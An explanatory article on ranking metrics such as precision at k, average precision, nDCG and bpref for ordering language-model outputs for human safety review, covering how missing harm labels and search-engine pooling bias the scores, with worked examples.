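# Ranking metrics for human review of model outputs when ground-truth labels are incomplete

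## Precision at k, review budgets and missing labels

Suppose a safety team can read 50 of the 10,000 outputs that a language model produced yesterday. An output is any single item that a human might review, such as an answer, a conversation or an agent transcript. A detector scores each output, and the team reads from the highest score down. Ranking metrics measure how good that ordering is. They come mostly from information retrieval, the study of search engines, and their standard forms assume that someone knows which of the 10,000 outputs are harmful. In practice, annotators have checked only part of the data, for only some kinds of harm, and have missed some of the harm in what they checked.

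The review budget, k, is the number of items people can read in a given period, which is 50 in this example. Precision at k (P@k) is the share of the k highest-ranked items that are truly positive, which here means harmful. If 40 of the 50 are harmful, P@50 is 0.80. The natural comparison is with the base rate, the share of all items that are truly positive. If 100 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful, the base rate is 0.01, which is also the P@50 a team would expect if it picked its 50 outputs at random.

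A low base rate can also make precision on a test set misleading. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, tested a detector for gambling-related harm on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. The detector flagged no harmless messages, so its precision was 100%. Using the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals for recall and the false-positive rate, the audit calculated that precision in ordinary traffic could fall to 73.4% if one message in ten is harmful, and to 20.0% if one in a hundred is. P@k measured on the real queue needs no such conversion, because it already reflects the real base rate.

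### Four measures of one ranking

Number the outputs by rank, with the highest score at rank 1. Let yᵢ be 1 if the output at rank i is truly positive and 0 otherwise, and let R be the number of true positives among all the outputs. Then:

P@k = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k

Recall at k = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / R

Recall at k is thus the share of all true positives that fall within the top k. Average precision (AP) takes the precision at each rank where a positive appears and averages these values over all R positives, with a zero for any positive that the ranking leaves out:

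AP = (1/R) × Σ yᵢ × P@i, summed over the whole ranking

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives each positive a credit that shrinks with its rank, then divides by the credit of the best possible ordering:

DCG@k = Σ yᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over ranks 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible ordering)

The version in Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* also handles degrees of relevance. It replaces yᵢ with 2ᵍ − 1 for an item with grade g, so an output that reviewers grade 2 counts three times as much as one they grade 1.

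*Modern Information Retrieval*, by Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, gives an example in which the collection has ten relevant documents and the ranking includes five of them, at ranks 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. P@5 and P@10 are both 0.40. AP is (1 + 0.67 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.33)/10, or 0.29 (the book prints 0.28 because the decimals were truncated). With binary relevance, nDCG@10 is 0.47.

P@k and recall at k have the same numerator, which gives a simple identity:

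Recall at k = P@k × k / R

On one queue with one budget, k/R is the same for every system, so recall is proportional to P@k and both measures rank systems in the same order. Steck and Xin (2010) point out the same proportionality for recommender systems in *A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems*. The only advantage of P@k over recall is that it can be calculated without knowing R.

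Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, ranked benchmark questions by how likely each was to be faulty and had experts check the top of the list. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so the team could compute recall. For their wider review of nine benchmarks, they reported precision at k (up to 84%) because it matches a setting where experts can check only k questions.

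The identity also limits both measures: P@k cannot exceed min(1, R/k), and recall at k cannot exceed min(1, k/R). In Stanford NLP's example, a query has 8 relevant documents, so even a perfect system has a precision at 20 of only 0.4. In the 10,000-output queue, the ceiling on P@50 is 1 when there are 100 harmful outputs, but drops to 0.40 on a day with 20. A dashboard that averages daily P@50 will then show a decline unrelated to the detector. For this reason, Stanford NLP says P@k averages badly, and calls it the least stable of the common measures. One remedy from search is R-precision, which sets k equal to R so that a perfect ranking always scores 1. It suits a review team poorly because the team's k depends on its staffing, not on the number of harmful outputs.

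Recall has its own ceiling here: 50 readings cannot find more than half of 100 harmful outputs. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, who study human review of language-model answers under a fixed budget, connect recall with the error rate among the answers that go out unread:

Residual risk = base rate × (1 − recall at k) / (1 − k/N)

N is the total number of outputs, here 10,000. A perfect ranking would lower the share of harmful outputs among the unread ones from 1.0% to about 0.5%. No detector could lower that share further without more reviewers.

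Gulati and Wunder also show a problem with a popular alternative, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative. They prove that, at a fixed base rate, AUROC is a linear function of recall averaged over every possible budget, from reading nothing to reading everything. The example team reads 0.5% of its outputs, and budgets up to that size are only 0.5% of the budgets averaged, so two detectors with nearly equal AUROC can put very different numbers of positives in the top 50.

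### When order inside the top k matters

P@k does not depend on the order of outputs within the top k. This is appropriate if people read all 50 outputs in the same session, because they will read a harmful output whether it is at rank 1 or rank 50. The size of the scores doesn't matter either. Gulati and Wunder note that any transformation that preserves the scores' order selects the same items, so a detector for a fixed-budget queue does not need calibrated probabilities.

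Order matters when reviewers may stop early. If the first four relevant items in the small ranking above move down to ranks 7 through 10, P@10 stays at 0.40, but AP falls from 0.29 to 0.15 and nDCG@10 from 0.47 to 0.27. A reviewer who stops after five items now finds no relevant items instead of two. For a reviewer certain to read all ten, the drops in AP and nDCG@10 would be misleading, because that reviewer still finds the same four relevant items.

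The choice among order-sensitive measures depends on why people stop reading. Sakai's lecture *Metrics, Statistics, Tests* relates Robertson's interpretation of AP, in which readers go down the list and stop at a relevant item, with equal probability at each of the R relevant ones. That could describe a searcher who has found enough, but it is an odd model of a reviewer who stops because a shift ends. Rank-biased precision, also in Sakai's lecture, looks closer. Its model is a reader who continues from each item to the next with constant probability p, whatever the item contained, and the measure is (1 − p) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ yᵢ. With p = 0.95, the reviewer reads 20 items on average and reaches rank 50 about 8% of the time. Rank-biased precision also doesn't require R, whereas AP divides by R and nDCG uses it to build the ideal ordering when there are fewer than k positives.

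Order also matters when delay does harm, for instance if a harmful conversation continues while it waits in the queue. The logarithm in nDCG then represents the harm from waiting, but it is a convention. A team that knows roughly how much harm an hour's delay does would do better to use that estimate instead.

### Ranking outputs and ranking categories

A harm taxonomy is a list, often a tree, of harm categories, and one output may fall under several. P@k is used for two kinds of ranking with such a taxonomy. A team can rank outputs, either for one category or for harm of any kind, and read the top k. Or a system can rank the categories for a single output, to tag it with the few that fit. The research field for very long lists of tags is extreme multi-label classification. Its goal, according to Schultheis, Qaraei and colleagues (2020) in *Unbiased Loss Functions for Extreme Classification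 With Missing Labels*, is to tag each item with a small subset of labels from an extremely large set.

In the tagging task, P@k is the share of the k top-ranked categories that are true of the output, averaged over outputs. An output with three true categories cannot score above 0.60 at k = 5. More importantly, P@k in this task does not compare outputs with each other. A tagger with an excellent P@5 could still be bad at picking the 50 of 10,000 outputs that most need review, so a score on one task is weak evidence about the other.

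A team with a separate queue for each category can combine the results with a macro average, which is the mean of the per-category scores, or a micro average, which is one score computed after pooling all the categories. If reviewers find 45 positives in 50 readings for one category and 1 in 10 for another, the macro average is (0.90 + 0.10)/2 = 0.50 and the micro average is 46/60 = 0.77. The micro average is the share of all readings in which reviewers found harm, while the macro average weights the two categories equally even though one had five times as many readings.

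### What missing labels do to the numbers

Everything so far assumes that the yᵢ are known. Schultheis and colleagues describe annotators as looking at an item and assigning the labels that come to mind. With a taxonomy of a hundred categories, annotators do not consider every category for every output. If asked about each label, they would confirm the ones they assigned and probably some of the ones they left out. A missing label is one that applies to an item but was not recorded. *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (2022) therefore treats labelling error as strongly one-sided, with many missing labels and few spurious ones.

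Labels for language-model outputs have the same gaps. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started from DeFacto, a dataset with human annotations of factual errors, and found many errors that the annotations had missed. Annotators filled the gaps by having a language model propose possible errors, including doubtful ones, and then checking them by hand.

An unjudged item is one that nobody has checked for the label in question, whereas a true negative is one that somebody checked and found clean. Evaluation scripts often treat the two alike. According to *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026), standard practice for recommender systems still counts items without recorded feedback as irrelevant, which causes systematic bias, not just noise.

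How large the bias is depends on propensity, the probability that a label which is true of an item was recorded. Write eᵢ for the propensity of output i, and assume that annotators never record a false label. The recorded label of a true positive then has expected value eᵢ, and that of a true negative is always 0. Adding these up over the top k and dividing by k gives the expected observed precision at k, that is, the value computed from the recorded labels:

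Expected observed P@k = true P@k × (mean propensity of the true positives in the top k)

For observed recall, the denominator shrinks as well. In place of all R positives it counts only the recorded ones, and their expected number is R times the mean propensity of all true positives. So:

Observed recall at k ≈ true recall at k × (mean propensity of the true positives in the top k) / (mean propensity of all true positives)

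The relation is approximate because the expectation of a ratio is not quite the ratio of the expectations, but the gap is small when there are many recorded positives. The mean propensity of all true positives is also the expected label recall, the share of a dataset's true labels that annotators recorded. Observed P@k is therefore too low on average unless annotators recorded every true positive in the top k, while observed recall can be too high or too low.

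Missing labels are harmless for comparing systems when the propensity is uniform, meaning that every true label is equally likely to be recorded. Bekker and Davis (2018) call this assumption "selected completely at random" in their survey, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. If annotators record each true label with probability 0.5, each system's expected P@k halves and the order of the systems stays the same. Recall remains approximately correct. Steck and Xin state this result for recommenders, provided that relevant ratings are missing at random.

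Even here, the order holds only in expectation. If two systems have 40 and 45 true positives in their top 50, with none in common, then at a propensity of 0.5 the worse system has more recorded positives about one time in four.

A uniform propensity is not very plausible for harm labels. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) describes the corresponding assumption for recommenders as unlikely to hold in practice. In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note that labeled positives may be the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Bekker and Davis give the medical example that diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. Similarly, a threat in plain words seems easier to label than one that only makes sense after twenty turns of conversation.

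*Propensity-scored Probabilistic Label Trees* (2021) takes an intermediate position, using one propensity per category that is the same for every item. If that were true of harm labels, all true labels in a single-category queue would be equally likely to be missing, and old labels would order detectors correctly on average. This uniformity would not hold in a queue for harm of any kind, because it mixes categories with different propensities. Schultheis and colleagues add that rare labels go missing more often than common ones, so the mixed queue would put a detector that is especially good at finding rare harms at a disadvantage.

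### A worked reversal

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful. Annotators labelled all 60 of the harmful outputs that are easy to recognise but none of the 40 that are hard to recognise. Each of two detectors selects its top 50 outputs.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy harmful outputs in the top 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Hard harmful outputs in the top 50 | 5 | 30 |
| True P@50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
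| Observed P@50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| True recall at 50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Observed recall at 50 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

The mean propensity of the true positives is 35/40, or 0.875, in A's top 50 and 15/45, or 0.33, in B's. Multiplying true precision by mean propensity gives an observed precision of 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70 for A and 0.90 × 0.33 = 0.30 for B. Label recall is 0.60, so A's observed recall is 0.40 × 0.875/0.60 = 0.58, well above its true value, while B's falls to 0.25. Anyone choosing by the old labels would therefore pick A by a wide margin. Using recall instead of precision would not have changed the choice, because the two measures rank the systems in the same order on the recorded labels as well as on the true ones.

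The skew in these labels is extreme, but a much milder one also reverses the order. If annotators recorded every easy case and three quarters of the hard ones, A's expected observed P@50 would be (35 + 3.75)/50 = 0.775 and B's would be (15 + 22.5)/50 = 0.75. A still scores higher, although B has the higher true P@50. For these two lists, the order reverses when hard outputs are less than 80% as likely as easy ones to have their label recorded. Less skew is needed when two systems are closer in true P@k.

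Suppose annotators are more likely to record a positive when similar items have a higher probability of being positive. Bekker and Davis prove that sorting items by their probability of being labelled positive then gives the same order as sorting them by their probability of being positive. The ideal ranking is therefore the same under recorded and true labels, but this does not guarantee that recorded labels will identify the better of two imperfect systems, such as A and B. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) warns that counting every unlabelled item as negative can lead to selecting the wrong model.

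Weighting each recorded label by the inverse of its propensity removes the bias if the propensities are known. However, according to *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021), such estimates are ill-suited to recall when propensities are very low. Weighting can't help in the example, because the hard outputs have a propensity of zero and so have no recorded labels to weight.

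The assumption of no false labels is also somewhat doubtful, at least for harm. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier with 14 harm categories, reviews the prompts that were labelled safe but flagged by the classifier, and concludes that a notable portion arguably should have been flagged. That is consistent with missing labels, although the developers were judging their own system's mistakes. But the paper also calls safety annotation inherently subjective, and subjective labels can also err towards harm. If annotators wrongly label a share f of the true negatives in the top k as positive, this adds (1 − true P@k) × f to observed P@k, which may then no longer be too low.

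### Old labels and fresh reading

These problems all come from scoring a new ranking against labels collected earlier, for another purpose or with another system. P@k does not require earlier labels, because the team can read the top 50 items from each system and calculate it directly. Truong and colleagues define the numerator as the number of questions that experts confirm as invalid after checking the top k, so missing labels elsewhere in the data do not affect the score. In the example, fresh reading gives 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B. For the system already in use, this reading adds no work because it is the review itself.

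Comparing two systems takes more work because people must read both lists. If the team reads only A's top 50 and adds what it finds to the label file, A's score rises to 0.80, while B's can rise only from items on both lists. If the team trusts the recorded positives, people need to read only the unlabelled items, 15 in A's list and 35 in B's.

*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) goes further by having people label a random sample of the apparent false positives and recomputing precision from the share that really are false. For B, this might mean reading 10 of the 35. About 30 of the 35 are harmful, so the corrected P@50 would centre on 0.90, with a standard error of roughly 0.07. This estimate is precise enough to show that the observed 0.30 is wrong, but not to separate B from A with any confidence.

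Reviewers can also make errors when they read outputs afresh. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, two expert annotators independently labelled 150 examples and agreed on 88% of the judgements. The count is also exact only for the day in question. If that day is treated as a sample from many similar days, 40 harmful outputs in 50 give a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.89 for the long-run P@50. The new labels cover only outputs on the two lists, so a third detector next month will bring up outputs that nobody has read.

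Reading the top 50 doesn't reveal R, the total number of harmful outputs in the queue, so each system's absolute recall is unknown. Their relative recall can still be calculated. Both systems rank the same queue with the same budget, so B's recall is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, times A's, whether the queue holds 100 harmful outputs or 400. To estimate R, reviewers have to sample from the 9,950 outputs below the cut-off.

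## Search-engine test collections judged only in part

Search-engine researchers have had to score rankings with incomplete labels since at least the 1990s. Their standard tool is the test collection, which consists of documents, search requests called topics, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. A system ranks the documents separately for each topic, so each topic corresponds to a review queue and each relevant document to a true positive. Once a collection exists, anyone can score a new system on it without paying people to read more documents.

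People judged every document for every topic in the first test collections, which were small. Nobody can do this for a collection of realistic size. The medical benchmark in *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026) has 63,650 passages and 3,185 queries, so complete judging would mean reading more than 200 million query-passage pairs.

### Pooling

The usual solution comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, whose evaluations go back to the 1990s. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, describe the procedure, called pooling:

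1. Each participant submits one or more runs. A run is a system's ranked list of documents for every topic.
2. For each topic, the organisers take the top documents, often the top 100, from a selection of the runs.
3. They merge these lists and remove duplicates. The result is the pool.
4. An assessor reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or not relevant.
5. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant, although nobody has read it for that topic.

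The TREC-8 collection of 1999 has about 525,000 newspaper and government documents and 50 topics. Participants submitted 129 runs, and for each topic the organisers pooled the top 100 documents from 71 of them. That would have been 7,100 documents per topic without overlap, but because the runs shared many documents, assessors read only about 1,740 per topic, or 0.3% of the collection. They found 4,728 relevant documents across all the topics.

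Pooling assumes that many good and varied systems will together find most of the relevant documents. The method is still in use. For example, *mamabench and mamaretrieval* pooled the top 20 passages from six retrieval systems and treated every other passage as not relevant.

For each run in the TREC-8 pool, assessors read the top 100 documents. The run's P@10 therefore has no missing labels, and a second reading would change it only where assessors disagree. Its recall and average precision (AP) are less certain because both divide by R, the number of relevant documents, and R counts only those in the pool.

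### Why a later system is at a disadvantage

Suppose a new system puts six relevant documents in its top ten. Assessors judged four of them because earlier systems had ranked them highly, but the other two never entered the pool. The new system's observed P@10 is therefore 0.40 instead of 0.60. An older system with five relevant documents in its top ten, all from the pool, scores 0.50 and looks better. A relevant document near the top of a pooled run had a labeling propensity of 1, while one that only the new system finds had a propensity of 0.

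Missing judgements are a problem when they are systematic, but a large share of unjudged documents is not a problem in itself. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of two runs in which about half the documents are unjudged, and sees no reason in that case to suspect that the gaps favour either run. *A Retrieval Evaluation Methodology for Incomplete Relevance Assessments* (Baillie, Azzopardi and Ruthven, 2007) describes systematic gaps in the 2005 TREC Robust-HARD collection. Its pool was shallow and perhaps came from systems that were too similar, and the judgements favoured systems that gave extra weight to query words in a document's title.

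Researchers still use a check that Zobel devised in 1998. They delete the relevant documents that only one participant contributed and rescore that participant's runs, as if it had not contributed to the collection. On TREC-8 this made almost no difference to automatic runs. The largest losses were in manual runs, in which people had refined the searches by hand and found many documents that no one else did. But the check can use only the systems that existed when the collection was built. As Voorhees and colleagues point out, it can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

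*Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) gives a quicker check. A topic's judgements are complete enough if no more than 40% of them are positive, a rule of thumb the organisers derived from simulations that left out some of the runs. The rule makes sense because, if most of what assessors read is relevant, there is probably more just outside the pool. Review queues with good detectors will often fail this test. In the earlier example, 40 of the 50 outputs that reviewers read from detector A were harmful. That is 80%, twice the limit, so those 50 labels alone would be a poor basis for scoring the next detector.

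### Thinning the judgements at random

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, tested how many judgements a collection could lose before its scores became unreliable. They took three TREC collections, with 73 to 124 runs each. For every topic, they shuffled the relevant documents and the judged nonrelevant ones separately and kept the first 90% of each list, then 80%, and so on down to 1%. They always kept at least one relevant and ten nonrelevant documents. They then rescored all the runs with each of the 16 reduced sets.

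They used Kendall's τ to compare system orders. It is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.9 means 5% of pairs are in opposite orders. Buckley and Voorhees treat orders with a τ above 0.9 as equivalent and see noticeable differences below 0.8.

Average P@10 and mean AP both fell steadily as judgements disappeared, as the propensity formula predicts for P@10.

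The order of the systems changed too. Under P@10, τ fell early and then stayed fairly flat. Random thinning keeps propensities almost uniform, which preserves the expected order, so most of the early fall must be due to chance. Buckley and Voorhees explain that P@10 is so exposed to chance because topics with many relevant documents dominate its average. Nearly every system does well on these topics, so they do little to distinguish systems. Even with all the judgements, two systems on TREC-8 had to differ by 0.093 in P@10 for 95% confidence that one was better, compared with 0.040 in mean AP.

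AP was not robust either, and its ranking of systems diverged from the original faster than the ranking produced by Buckley and Voorhees's new measure. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from the smallest sets, because with 5% of the judgements left, between 26% and 40% of topics had only one relevant document.

### Bpref: using only judged documents

The new measure, bpref (for "binary preference"), ignores unjudged documents and counts how often a judged nonrelevant document comes before a relevant one:

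bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − nᵣ / R), summed over the judged relevant documents in the ranking

Here R is the number of documents that assessors judged relevant for the topic, and nᵣ is the number of judged nonrelevant documents ranked above relevant document r, counting only the first R of them. A relevant document that the system did not retrieve adds nothing.

Take this ranking of ten documents, and suppose assessors know of a fourth relevant document that the system missed, so R = 4:

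| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | relevant | unjudged | not relevant | relevant | unjudged | not relevant | relevant | not relevant | unjudged | not relevant |

If unjudged documents count as not relevant, P@10 is 0.30 and AP is (1 + 2/4 + 3/7)/4 = 0.48. For bpref, the relevant document at rank 1 scores 1 because no judged nonrelevant document ranks above it. The one at rank 4 has one above it and scores 0.75, and the one at rank 7 has two and scores 0.50. Bpref is (1 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0)/4 = 0.56. Adding more unjudged documents anywhere in the list would not change bpref.

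This formula is coarse when R is one or two, so Buckley and Voorhees's experiments used a variant, bpref-10, which replaces the R inside the sum with 10 + R and counts up to 10 + R nonrelevant documents. In the example, bpref-10 gives 0.70. The τ for its system ranking stayed above 0.9 until only a quarter of the judgements were left on TREC-8, and until half were left on TREC-10, the noisiest collection. But on TREC-10, P@10 had a slightly higher τ than bpref-10 once 40% or fewer of the judgements remained.

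Bpref is valid if, at any rank, a relevant document is as likely to have been in the judged pool as a nonrelevant one. The experiment removed judgments at random, which guarantees this condition, so it was a favourable test of bpref. Buckley and Voorhees acknowledge that a good system that works in a new way might retrieve more unjudged nonrelevant documents. Bpref would not count those mistakes, so the system's score would be too high.

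### Inferred average precision

Two years later, Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, proposed estimating AP itself from a random sample of judgements. They start by describing AP as the chance of success in a random experiment. If you pick a relevant document at random, note its rank k, and then pick a random rank from 1 to k, AP is the chance that the document at the second rank is relevant. Picking a relevant document that the system missed counts as a failure.

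Now suppose that assessors judge only a random sample of the pool. For each sampled relevant document at rank k, the estimate is:

Expected precision at k = 1/k + (d/k) × (rel + ε) / (rel + nonrel + 2ε)

The 1/k is the chance of picking the relevant document itself. Of the documents ranked above it, d belong to the pool, and the sample includes rel relevant and nonrel nonrelevant ones. The last fraction estimates what proportion of the d documents are relevant, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Documents outside the pool still count as not relevant. Inferred AP is the average of these values over all the sampled relevant documents, with zeros for those the system did not retrieve.

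In the ten-document ranking, suppose the unjudged documents at ranks 2 and 9 were in the pool but not in the sample, while the one at rank 5 was outside the pool. The calculation goes as follows:

- Rank 1: 1.
- Rank 4: three pool documents lie above it, and of the two judged ones, one is relevant. The estimate is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.625.
- Rank 7: five pool documents lie above it, and of the four judged ones, two are relevant. The estimate is 1/7 + 5/7 × 1/2 = 0.50.
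- Missed document: 0.

Inferred AP is 2.125/4 = 0.53. (The constant ε makes no difference here because both fractions are exactly one half.)

On TREC-8 with 30% of the judgements, inferred AP had a typical error of 0.019 against AP computed from the full judgements, and its ordering of systems had a τ of 0.92 with the full-judgement ordering. Bpref-10 had an error of 0.070 and a τ of 0.90. With 5% of the judgements, inferred AP had an error of 0.046 and a τ of 0.84, while bpref-10 had an error of 0.197 and a τ of 0.81. Some of the difference in error is unsurprising because bpref was not designed to estimate AP, but inferred AP also ordered the systems slightly better.

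The method depends on the sample being random. It also inherits the weakness of pooling, because a new system's unpooled finds count as failures. Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, apply random sampling more widely, to many ranking measures and to comparisons among several systems. For P@k the simplest estimator of this kind is:

Estimated P@k = (1/k) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the judged items in the top k

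Here πᵢ is the probability that the evaluators select item i for judging. If they read each item with probability 0.5, every positive they find counts as two. This is inverse-propensity weighting again, and it still misses items that had no chance of selection, but here the evaluators know the probabilities because they set them.

### Deleting unjudged items

Sakai suggested the simpler approach of deleting the unjudged documents and applying an ordinary measure to the condensed ranking. In the example, the relevant documents move up to ranks 1, 3 and 5, and AP becomes (1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/4 = 0.57.

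This is close to bpref's 0.56, but the two can differ a lot when R is large. Bpref divides the number of nonrelevant documents above a relevant one by R, whereas AP on the condensed list in effect divides it by the relevant document's rank. Suppose R is 100 and the list starts with a nonrelevant document followed by a relevant one. The relevant document loses 1% of its credit under bpref and half under AP. When Sakai tested these measures with some judgements removed at random, AP on condensed lists was more robust than bpref.

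Judgements removed at random are again easier to handle than biased ones. In *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments* (2009), Sakai reduced the number of systems and documents in the pool, so that the remaining judgements favoured certain systems or the top of the pool. Condensed lists were then not necessarily better than ordinary ones, although AP on condensed lists still generally beat bpref.

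Deleting unjudged documents from a ranking treats them as if they were relevant about as often as the judged ones around them. In a pooled collection this usually overestimates their relevance, because documents that many systems rank highly are more likely to be relevant than documents that none of the earlier systems ranked highly. When TREC assessors judged 3,842 more TREC-8 documents for Voorhees and colleagues, they found only 158, or 4%, relevant.

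Deleting unjudged documents before scoring can rank a new system too high. Suppose the new system's top ten has four judged relevant documents, one judged nonrelevant document and five unjudged ones, of which one is relevant. Its true P@10 is 0.50. Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant gives 0.40, while deleting them gives 4/5, or 0.80. An old system with six relevant documents in a fully judged top ten scores 0.60, so deletion ranks the new system first when it should be second.

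Harm labels pose a more basic problem because they often include no explicit negatives. Deleting everything unlabelled then leaves only positives, so systems A and B in the earlier example of a reversal would both have a precision of 1.00. Bpref also fails, because without judged negatives it reduces to observed recall. To use either method, a team has to record which outputs people checked and found harmless.

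### Best-case and worst-case intervals

A more cautious option is to leave the unjudged items open and report a range. Count them all as irrelevant for the lower end and all as relevant for the upper end. With u unjudged items in the top k:

Lowest P@k = (judged relevant items in the top k) / k

Highest P@k = (judged relevant items in the top k + u) / k

The ten-document ranking has three relevant and three unjudged documents, so its P@10 is between 0.30 and 0.60. A rival with a fully judged P@10 of 0.70 is certainly better on this topic. A rival at 0.50 could be better or worse, and reading the three unjudged documents would settle the comparison.

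Rank-biased precision, which assumes that a reader continues from each item to the next with constant probability p, uses the same idea. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper note in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* that there is an upper limit on how much the unseen part of a ranking could add to the score. This limit is called the residual. With p = 0.8, the three relevant documents in the example give a score of 0.35. The three unjudged ones could add 0.28, and everything below rank 10 could add 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. The score therefore lies between 0.35 and 0.74.

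The part of a ranking below the cut-off matters more when readers are more patient. *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference* (2014) bounds the difference between two systems by counting everything below the cut-off as relevant for one and irrelevant for the other. For lists of ten and p = 0.9, the items below the cut-off alone can produce a difference of 0.35. P@k avoids this problem because it ignores everything below rank k.

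Lu and colleagues warn that uncertainty is harder to measure for AP and nDCG because both depend on R, the number of relevant documents. New labels can lower these scores. When assessors added their 158 relevant documents to TREC-8, the best manual run's mean AP fell from 0.469 to 0.459 because R grew faster than the run's count of relevant documents.

Intervals require no assumption about why items are unjudged, only that the existing judgements are right, but they are wide. In the worked reversal, if every unlabelled output counts as unjudged, P@50 lies between 0.70 and 1.00 for system A and between 0.30 and 1.00 for system B. These ranges contain the true values, 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B. Because the ranges overlap, the team would have had reason not to choose A on the old labels, but no basis for choosing B either.

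As a middle option between a single score and a full interval, Baillie and colleagues report the share of judged documents in each system's top k alongside its precision, and test both for significant differences. When one system has significantly higher precision, they consider the win weak if its share of judged documents is also significantly higher, and strong if its share is similar or lower. They also consider a tie weak when the shares differ, because the system with fewer judged documents may have relevant ones that nobody has judged.

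### Old collections and neural retrieval systems

Neural retrieval systems are the main real-world test of whether old judgements remain usable. They can match a query to a document that uses different words, so they may find relevant documents that older keyword systems missed. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) noted that nobody had systematically analysed whether collections built with traditional systems could be used to evaluate neural ones.

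The new TREC-8 judgements tested this directly. Voorhees and colleagues produced five new runs, three of them neural, and pooled their top 50 documents with those of 52 old runs that had not been in the original pool, which gave the 3,842 documents for assessors to read. They then scored all 134 runs twice, once with the old judgements and once with the expanded set. The τ between the two orders was 0.9991 for P@10 and 0.9933 for mean AP, so of the 8,911 pairs of runs, only about 4 changed places under P@10 and about 30 under mean AP. No run gained more than 23 relevant documents across the 50 topics.

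This is good evidence for TREC-8, with two reservations. First, the neural models had been trained on other data, and two of the three scored below BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. A stronger system might place more unjudged relevant documents near the top, although Voorhees and colleagues think it unlikely to find enough to matter. Second, TREC-8 relied heavily on manual searches, which few later collections have the resources to match. Those searches contributed 1,131 relevant documents that no others had found, and the new pools recovered fewer than 100 of these.

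Results are worse for collections with shallower pools or more documents. Lu and colleagues found that the pools for the ClueWeb collections, which organisers built from about the top 20 documents of each run, lack resilience. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helps run TREC, discourages use of the 2021 Deep Learning collection because its much larger document set led to pooling bias. They also had new annotators rejudge part of the 2019 collection. The overall order of systems was stable, with a τ of 0.897, but some models dropped considerably. They suspect that years of development on the same judgements have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions.

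Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, measured how many relevant passages were unlabelled in parts of two widely used benchmarks, BEIR and RobustQA. They pooled the top ten passages from 25 retrieval systems for 3,657 queries, then used language models, with human help on disputed cases, to label the passages that the original annotators had not. This added 29,824 relevant passages to the 6,976 already known. On average, 17.1% of the passages in a system's top ten were relevant but unlabelled, so observed P@10 was too low by 0.171.

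The shortfall varied by system. It was 0.065 for Contriever (an older neural system), 0.146 for BM25, and 0.223 for MuGI, which has a language model rewrite the query before BM25 runs. The old labels therefore understated MuGI's P@10 by 0.158 relative to Contriever's. With the new labels, 20 of the 25 systems changed rank on a related measure, the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top ten. The exact figures are uncertain because automatic labeling correctly rejected only 91.9% of irrelevant passages in a test against experts. At that rate, roughly a quarter of the 29,824 additions could be wrong.

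The newest study, *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), compared 11 systems, most built on current embedding models, on four benchmarks, with a language model as the judge. In a version of Zobel's check, they removed the documents that only one family of systems had contributed and counted them as irrelevant. Across the six families, this swapped the order of 10 pairs of systems on TREC-COVID, 8 on the financial benchmark FiQA, 1 on FinRAGBench-V and none on Natural Questions. The largest loss in nDCG@10 was 0.055 on TREC-COVID but only 0.008 on Natural Questions, where the families retrieved more of the same documents. Passing this check on one collection is therefore weak evidence that the same systems would pass it on another.

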